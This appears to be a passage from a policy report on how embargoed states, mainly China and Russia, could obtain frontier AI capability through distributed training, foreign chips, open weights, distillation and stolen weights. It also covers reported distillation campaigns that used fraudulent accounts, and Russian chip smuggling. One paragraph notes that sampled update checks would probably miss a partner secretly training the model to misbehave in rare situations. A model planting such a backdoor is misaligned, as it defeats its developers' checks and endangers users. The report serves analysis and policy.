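| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 5.5% of time spent on exchanges | 210 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 nodes, mostly consumer chips | 37% less output per unit of compute | 3,900 times |

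The losses aren't directly comparable. Lidin and colleagues measured only waiting time. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then took 70 seconds to exchange updates, over ordinary connections of no more than 500 megabits a second down and 110 up. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, compared Pluralis-8B's whole system with a normal H100 cluster. Their network was also much less stable, as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days.

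Covenant-72B is the best evidence that a model trained this way can be reasonably good. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as much text. But Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2 on some other tests. LLaMA-2 also came out in 2023, so matching it was not impressive by 2026. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored only 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as guessing among four answers.

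Besides the waiting time, splitting training across sites makes it less efficient, because merged updates improve the model less than ordinary training would. Drawing on a 2025 study of DiLoCo, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each doubling of the number of sites reduces efficiency by the same proportion, two sites would need about 14% more compute than one, and a hundred sites about 2.5 times as much. So 32,000 H100s scattered across a hundred small data centers would be worth about 13,000 in one place. Ten clusters the size of INF Tech's could together match a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days, but a single site would need only six or seven times INF Tech's chips. These figures are rough, because nobody has tested the method near frontier scale.

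Large US companies have enough chips, but they are interested in distributed training because they struggle to find enough electricity in one place. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such runs, in which one company links its own clusters, from community projects over the internet. Partner governments would have a few big sites and fast private lines, like the company, but no single owner to settle disputes, like a community project.

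### Is the limit bandwidth, trust or chips?

The main limit is the number of chips. Exchanging data took up only a twentieth of Covenant-72B's training time, so better compression would hardly shorten training. Running at 40% of their peak, 160 B200s would need about 22 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Volunteers are unlikely to supply enough computing power for a frontier model soon. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used in distributed training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. That depends on how many chips people contribute. At its peak, the largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, could have performed only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Paying contributors could attract much more computing power,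 judging by Bitcoin's network, which has about $30 billion of equipment. Epoch AI still doubts that decentralized developers will reach frontier scale this decade.

A partner government could supply the chips much faster. An allotment of 35,000 GB300s provides about as much compute as 80,000 H100s, or about 3% of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China has or can use. Because the chips are new and could work as a single cluster, they would add proportionally more to one Chinese laboratory's training capacity than to China's total compute.

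Trust becomes the harder problem once a willing partner has enough chips. With DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so either partner can leave with a copy at any time. This suits an embargoed developer worried about losing access, but the partner may not want to give away a model that it spent hundreds of millions of dollars of chip time on. Pluralis-8B avoids this by giving each participant only some of the model's layers, so nobody holds all the weights. The embargoed developer would then depend on the network just to run the model, and would lose the main advantage of joint development.

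Partners could also damage each other's work. Covenant-72B had at least 70 different participants, who could join without an invitation. Its software therefore tested a sample of their updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions, and limited how much any one update could change the weights. Such tests catch lazy or broken contributions, but are less likely to catch a partner that secretly trains the model to misbehave in rare situations, because that would barely affect its average predictions.

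The chip owner also has to weigh its relationship with Washington. If G42 or Humain accepted help from a Chinese laboratory, it would risk losing future shipments of Nvidia chips, and American companies are already offering both firms partnerships. A Malaysian operator with mostly Chinese customers has less to gain from good relations with the United States, though it too depends on US chips.

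## Can access to foreign trained models replace computing power?

Access to foreign models can replace most of the computing power a developer would use to recreate existing models, but much less of what it needs to serve a model to many users or build a better one. In December 2026, anyone could download a model about three months behind the best public ones without paying for its training.

A developer can benefit from someone else's training by downloading open weights, distilling a closed model (training on its outputs), or stealing a closed model's weights.

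| Method | What the developer gets | Compute it still needs | What it doesn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A complete model to run and modify | Chips to run the model, plus a few for further training | The training data and much of the method |
| Distillation | Examples of a stronger model's work | Chips to train a model of its own and run it | The weights, and often the full reasoning |
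| Stolen weights | An exact copy of a closed model | Chips to run the model | The training data, the method and later versions |

### What anyone can download

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score.

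| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

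Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found the largest gap, 8–10 months on tests with secret questions, compared with 4–6 months on public tests. Developers can prepare for public tests, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in the training data. Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks also makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Three months is therefore probably near the low end of the real lag.

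Without paying for training, any embargoed state thus already has a model about as good as the best public American one of September 2026, or perhaps of the previous spring. Models of this class can do serious work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates.

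China gains less from foreign open-weight models than other embargoed states do, because Chinese companies make the best ones. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, matched a closed model about three months older than the one China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched. Foreign closed models are more valuable to Chinese developers than foreign open ones.

A free model still needs chips to run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy fills 35 H100s. A university or ministry could obtain that many, though not enough to serve millions of people.

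The weights also reveal little about how the developer made them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the full data recipe. A recipient can adapt such a model but can't repeat its training with improvements, and doesn't learn which of the developer's experiments failed.

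### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

Adapting a finished model by training it on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning. It costs so little because the amount of computation grows with the amount of text. If each token takes as much work as it did in the original training, then

$$\text{fine-tuning chip-hours} = \text{original chip-hours} \times \frac{\text{fine-tuning tokens}}{\text{original tokens}}.$$

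DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours and about 14.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, or $2 a chip-hour. For the fine-tuning set, take 20 billion tokens, the size that Interconnects gives for the open-source model Olmo 3. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on that much text would take

$$2{,}788{,}000 \times \frac{20 \times 10^{9}}{14.8 \times 10^{12}} \approx 3{,}800$$

chip-hours. At the same price, that is about $7,500, or 1/740 of the cost of the original training. A cluster of 64 chips could finish in two and a half days. Fine-tuning runs often use chips less efficiently, but even at a fifth of the efficiency the bill would be under $40,000.

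The training examples can cost far more than the chips. Twenty billion tokens of output would cost $1 million from Claude Fable, at its list price of $50 per million tokens, but only about $17,000 from DeepSeek V4. A developer with little money might therefore prefer a slightly weaker teacher model.

Fine-tuning takes little computing power partly because it changes the model little. It can teach a model a new language, a specialty or a style of reasoning, but fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens won't turn a 2024 model into a 2026 frontier model. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours, mainly for reinforcement learning, to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1, 39 times as many as in the example.

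### How distillation works

Fine-tuning adds whatever is in the examples, so the best examples come from a stronger model. The researchers who introduced "knowledge distillation" in 2015 trained a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gave to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities, according to Interconnects, so a student can learn only from the text the teacher writes. The process usually goes like this:

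1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing software bugs or using a web browser. It can write them, generate them with another model or take them from its own users' conversations.
2. The teacher answers the prompts. Its reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Anthropic now gives users only a summary of Claude's reasoning.
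3. The developer discards wrong or badly written answers, often using a model as the judge.
4. The student trains on the remaining examples, learning to predict each next token of the teacher's answer.
5. The student then attempts new tasks by itself, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to success. The teacher can help by writing tasks and grading attempts.

For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, supervised training in step 4 minimizes

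$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}\right),$$

where p_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to the teacher's actual next token. The loss L is zero only if the student predicts every token with certainty.

A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University carried out a small version of steps 1–4 in 2024. According to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

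Distillation appeals to developers short of chips because the teacher model does the compute-intensive reasoning on someone else's hardware. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team could pay for the answer to a difficult question once and reuse it. In this sense, distillation is another way to rent American chips, and according to Interconnects, it is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs.

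Reinforcement learning is much harder to outsource to the teacher model. The student has to learn from its own successes and mistakes, so the developer must generate the student's attempts on its own chips, which takes most of the compute. Drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills other models, Beren (2026) reports in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives the student a starting point, and that the large gains in ability come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips, so limiting chips limits distillation too.

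### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of getting around these restrictions through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

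Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers in September. Its counts cover different periods, so the table also gives a daily average.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one group |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May–July | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
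| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

These counts overstate the amount of training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude in its research on model design. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept some exchanges for training. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts from resellers, and MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company.

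The US government has also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. A White House memorandum of April 23 described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China, according to CNAS (2026). On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that the six had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

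Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic said only one of its distillation cases involved Fable-class models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was a failed one by Zhipu. Kimi K3's score on Raschka's measure matched that of a closed model from April, before Fable 5 came out in June. This doesn't rule out distillation from Fable, which could have helped with particular skills, but the public evidence for it is thin.

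Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers have also distilled American models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

### China's defense

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in AsiaOne. After the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026)).

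The Chinese officials are right that the technique is standard. The American company Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers also build products on Chinese open models. But these examples don't answer the complaint about fake accounts and breached terms, since Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use.

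### How close does a student get to its teacher?

In January 2025, DeepSeek tested how well a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, could learn from R1. It trained the smaller model on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1, a method called distillation. The model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no distilled examples, it scored only 47%. Distillation thus worked better for a small model, but DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

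Student models can do even better on a narrow task. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), five frontier models together predicted which parts of a document would hold readers' attention. A student with 8 billion parameters, trained on their scores for 10,000 documents, kept 90% of their advantage over a simple baseline and did about as well as the best single frontier model. Tripling the teacher data barely helped a simpler student, so the student's ability mattered more than the number of examples.

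Results vary much more when the task has several parts. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a student with fewer than a billion parameters that learned to summarize and classify text. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained student and its teacher the training closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{untrained student}}{\text{teacher} - \text{untrained student}}$$

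The student model closed 92% of the gap in summary length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source. It had learned the form of a good summary more than how to get the facts right, and casual users might not notice this.

Harder problems also leave a larger gap. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested a student model with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

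| Training of the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Worked solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Worked solutions greatly improved scores on the easier problems, but on the harder ones they added at most five points over final answers alone. The untrained student model scored so low that some of the improvement probably came from learning how to set out an answer.

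Distillation can make a student model worse at some tasks, as *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found for at least one student. The paper also found that a stronger teacher did not reliably help. *Rec-Distill* (2026), which studied recommendation systems rather than chatbots, found that distillation improved students of every size but that smaller ones learned less from a large teacher.

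Most of these students are far smaller than a frontier model, so the percentages don't carry over directly to Kimi or Qwen. A large student should learn more, but it also costs more to train, and a developer without a good open-weight model to start from would have to pay for that training.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

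Interconnects mostly supported the second view after Anthropic's February report. Assuming 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange, it estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150–400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. It predicted that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, and argued that distillation was probably not crucial to any of the three companies.

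The September figures weaken part of that argument. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks were 80 times its earlier total. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens, or 10–25% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Companies probably would not collect this much data if it had little value. Anthropic also says its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it hasn't published detailed results.

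Still, a developer could collect a great deal of data for a modest gain, so the number of exchanges measures effort rather than benefit. To measure the benefit, someone would have to train the same large model with and without the distilled data. Only the Chinese companies could do that for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results. Anthropic competes with them and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The evidence is consistent with distillation contributing substantially, particularly in coding and in agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), but it doesn't show that distillation is the main cause.

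### Can a follower overtake?

A student model can outperform its teacher. Interconnects points out that Claude Sonnet was for a time better than Opus, Anthropic's larger model, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied distillation during the long first stage of training and found that several students outscored their teachers on many benchmarks. A student in that stage usually also learns from a large body of ordinary text, so it isn't limited to what it can learn from the teacher.

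Overtaking the teacher model's owner is harder because the owner keeps training new models with far more chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways for a laboratory with little compute to compete: inventing better algorithms and data, copying the leaders' innovations, and training on the leaders' outputs. Only the first offers a chance of getting ahead. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly feared that their own method could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

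Recent rates of improvement are a poor guide to when a follower would take the lead. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But a developer that learns from the leaders can improve quickly while it is behind and will tend to slow down as it gets close, since there is less left to copy.

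tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what would happen if American laboratories deliberately slowed down. They divide Chinese models' abilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States, which includes distillation and smuggled chips. If the homegrown part is large, China would soon take the lead. If most of the progress comes from American models, Chinese progress would slow too. The present lag is compatible with either case.

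Foreign models could also help a follower indirectly. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that a distilled model can improve the "starting position" for developing the next one. Claude's work for Alibaba included building practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which saves researchers' time as well as chips. But Alibaba can use only what Anthropic sells, while Anthropic's researchers can use newer models before their release. A follower with enough chips might still turn this help into an original advance, but one with few chips would struggle to test its ideas.

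### What stolen weights would add

The 2026 accusations concern model outputs. A thief with a closed model's weights would have the whole model, including skills that no one had thought to ask about. The thief could read the model's full reasoning and use the exact probabilities that the owner hides, which would make distillation into smaller models more effective. The thief could also fine-tune the model without the owner knowing the purpose, and no one could end the thief's access by closing an account.

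The thief would avoid the final training run, which for a 10²⁶ FLOP model takes about 70 million H100-hours and costs $140 million at $2 an hour. It would also benefit from all the experiments the owner had paid for, without learning what they were. It would still lack the training data, the code and the people who could build the next version. Running the model might take extra work, because the owner may have designed its software for chips the thief doesn't have, such as Google's TPUs.

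If open-weight models stay three or four months behind the best public model, a stolen copy of that model would keep its advantage over a free download for only about that long. An unreleased model would be worth more, since laboratories may reach a given level of capability well before they sell it. To stay ahead after that, the thief would need to steal again or have enough chips to train a successor.

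## How far can Russia, Iran and North Korea get with foreign help?

Russia, Iran and North Korea can probably run and adapt foreign open-weight models, but none is known to have anywhere near enough chips to train a frontier model quickly enough to compete. China's experience with open models therefore applies to them fairly well, but its experience with chips mostly doesn't, because Chinese companies had large stocks of Nvidia hardware, a domestic chip industry and easier access to foreign suppliers and banks.

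The answer depends heavily on what a state wants to do:

| Goal | Chips needed | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a near-frontier model | About 35 H100s for one copy of Kimi K3 | Does so already | Probably, on a small scale | Probably, for a few users |
| Adapt one for military or cyber work | About 64 for a few days | Yes | Probably | Probably, at least a smaller model |
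| Train a frontier model | About 32,000 H100s for 90 days | Not without far more foreign hardware | No | No |

The answers for Iran and North Korea are less certain, because neither government publishes reliable figures on its AI chips.

### How many chips does Russia have?

Russia's best-documented AI machines date from before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The state-controlled bank Sberbank (Sber), which develops the GigaChat models, had more than 700 of Nvidia's A100s in one machine, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Sberbank launches the most powerful supercomputer in Russia, Christofari Neo*. The search company Yandex had about 3,800 A100s in three machines. An A100 has about 32% of an H100's speed, so the four machines together equal roughly 1,400 H100e.

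Moscow State University announced another supercomputer, MSU-270, in August 2023. Its rector said that at 400 petaflops (400 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) it might be the second or third most powerful in the world, according to T-invariant's *Sunny peak of Sparrow Hills* (2024). But the usual world ranking measures 64-bit arithmetic, and the university's figure probably counts operations on shorter numbers. If it counts 16-bit operations, MSU-270 has about as much computing power as 400 H100s.

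Together, the Sber, Yandex and university machines would need more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in two to four months, depending on how much speed they lose without the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used. The three separate owners would have to pool their machines to finish even this smaller run in that time.

US sanctions do not seem to have fully halted Russia's imports of the chips it needs for training, although AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report, says they have. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers with advanced Nvidia or AMD chips between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. At eight chips a server, they would hold about 8,900 chips, with several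 times the computing power of the older machines.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle later found in customs data that Russia had imported more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion began. More than 300 companies supplied them, including firms in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China, and most made only one shipment, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. Finnish authorities have charged the head of one intermediary with violating sanctions.

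Yle's total is much smaller than the value of the Indian servers alone, so it probably leaves out many servers that other companies build around Nvidia's chips. It also includes hardware that isn't for training models. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and drones, turned up in the wreckage of Russian weapons. These modules matter on the battlefield but are almost useless for training a large language model.

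Together, the Indian servers and the older machines come to about 11,000 H100e, if all the servers arrived and had chips about as fast as the H100. That is less than half a percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for China. In one cluster, they could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about nine months, but there is no public evidence that anyone in Russia has such a cluster. The true total could be considerably higher, since the Indian shipments are only one case that reporters happened to find.

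### Why money doesn't solve the problem

The flow of servers to Russia seems to have shrunk since 2024. The Russian company Kodik says that parallel imports of GPU servers (imports without the brand owner's consent) fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Delivery times rose from two months to six, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026).

Russian buyers also pay a large premium. The head of the Russian cloud provider Selectel, cited in *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов* (Antipov, 2026), said that an Nvidia server for modern AI models costs them at least $1 million, compared with $450,000–500,000 in the United States. He said that Nvidia had tightened its checks in mid-2026 but delivery was still possible. In December, RBC-Ukraine reported an allegation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus that shell companies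 had sent H100s and H200s to Russia through China, and that this supply had recently run into problems.

The Russian government caused some of the shortage itself. According to ServerNews' *Власти России собираются упростить импорт IT-оборудования для ЦОД* (2026), it removed about two dozen computer brands from the list of permitted parallel imports in May 2026, which raised data centers' costs, and was working on a correction by October. The fall from thousands of servers to dozens therefore can't be attributed to US enforcement alone.

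The 14,000 or so Blackwells for a 90-day frontier run would fill 1,750 eight-chip servers, which would cost about $1.75 billion at $1 million each. Sber could afford that, as it is around a tenth of the bank's 2024 profit. The bank also expects to earn about 500 billion roubles ($6 billion) from AI in 2026, according to Независимая газета's *Сбер на искусственном интеллекте в этом году заработает около 500 миллиардов рублей* (2026). That is 20 times Russia's AI software market in 2025, so most of it probably comes from using AI within the bank's own business rather than from selling models. But Kodik's figures suggest that all Russian buyers together imported far fewer than 1,750 of these servers in 2026.

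Financial sanctions make large purchases harder. In April 2022, the US Treasury froze Sber's US assets and barred Americans from dealing with it. In June 2024, it warned that foreign banks could face sanctions for significant transactions with blocked Russian institutions, including Sber. It also banned the supply of some IT services and business software over the cloud. A Malaysian data center could take Alibaba's money with little risk before November 2026, but if it took Sber's, its bank could lose access to the dollar system.

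Russia has lost skilled workers as well as suppliers. Its digital minister said in late 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, around a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) argues that weak property rights and courts are a deeper problem than sanctions. One of its examples is Nebius, a Dutch company set up by Yandex's founder, which won a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. But leaving Russia gave Nebius easier access to chips as well as better institutions, so its success doesn't show which mattered more. The chip shortage alone is enough to explain why Russia hasn't trained a frontier model.

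### What are Russian models built on?

Sber trains its main models itself but borrows foreign designs. In November 2025 it released GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with 702 billion parameters and an architecture much like DeepSeek-V3's. The model uses about 36 billion parameters for each token. If Sber trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, the run took about

$$6 \times (36 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

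or 3% of a 2026 frontier run. Sber unveiled newer versions of GigaChat in November 2026.

Yandex has borrowed weights as well as methods. It started training YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. T-Bank, a Russian bank, built its T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen3. Starting from existing weights saves most of the cost of the first stage of training, and Alibaba doesn't have to sell anything to a Russian company.

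Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's generative AI division, said its models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps twelve behind the best American ones (Фещук, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). He blamed limited access to chips but said that following others also let Sber spend less on development. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, gave the same six-month figure and said the winners are those who can run many experiments in parallel (Говорит Москва, *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*). Sber has an interest in seeming competitive, so the real lag may be longer.

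By Sber's own account, a Russian company can get a better model by downloading a Chinese one. Many companies do this. *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that customers of MTS, one of Russia's large cloud providers, used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. On Yandex's platform, Qwen and DeepSeek accounted for 35% of usage, and OpenAI's open-weight models accounted for another 7.5%.

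This takes little hardware. The MTS total averages about 26,000 tokens a second, and DeepSeek reported in 2025 that one server with eight H800s generated about 14,800 tokens a second. Even with a tenfold allowance for busy periods and less efficient software, about 20 such servers would be enough.

Demand could outgrow supply, though. Russian companies' use of cloud GPUs grew about sixfold in a year, and the most widely used GPU in one survey was Nvidia's A4000, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026). The A4000 is a workstation card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of Kimi K3 would fill 175 of them. Many companies will have to use smaller models or rent servers. That may suit them, since most Russian buyers want balanced systems for running models rather than the largest clusters, according to CNews' *Что происходит на российском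 рынке ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026).

Sber also has a programming and cybersecurity model, GigaCode Agentic, which can carry out multi-step tasks by itself (CNews' *В Сбербанке разработана универсальная агентная модель с навыками программиста* (2026)). A bank has ordinary defensive uses for such a model, but similar skills help attackers. Russia's government doesn't need Sber's model for cyberattacks, because the best Chinese open-weight models are probably stronger and the government can fine-tune them in private.

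### Which of Russia's partnerships have delivered anything?

Russia has announced a lot of international cooperation on AI but can show little hardware from it. In December 2024 Putin said that Russia would develop AI with partners in the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, and presented an alliance of national AI associations. Such an alliance can organize research and conferences, but it doesn't supply chips. India's largest known contribution to Russian AI is the 1,111 servers from Shreya, which were sold commercially, outside the alliance.

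Russia's supercomputer plans are also far ahead of deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes a plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000–15,000 H100s. Even one would take more chips than the largest reported shipment. Russia has no GPUs of its own to use instead, which is why a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI hardware in critical infrastructure and state systems, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026).

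Kazakhstan could prove more useful to Russia. After Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centers and supercomputers, Putin signed a new decree that lets Russian companies use data centers abroad if the security services agree. In November 2026, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome in his country's market. A month earlier, the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding had said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

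At eight chips a server, Freedom's cluster would have 2,400 chips, about as many as INF Tech's in Jakarta. It could do roughly a sixth of a frontier training run in 90 days. The chips are still on order, and AsiaOne reports no agreement to rent them to Russians. Freedom's founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship and cut his business ties to the country in 2022. His company is also listed on Nasdaq in New York, so it would risk a great deal by serving Sber.

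### Could China supply Russia with chips?

During Putin's visit to China in May 2026, Gref said he was "hoping" to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (2026). A person with knowledge of his talks there later called them inconclusive. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* reports that Sber already has some Chinese hardware alongside its stockpiled Western GPUs, and argues that it would need large volumes of two Huawei chips, the Ascend 950PR for processing users' prompts and the 950DT for training. Huawei wasn't expected to ship the 950DT until the last quarter of 2026.

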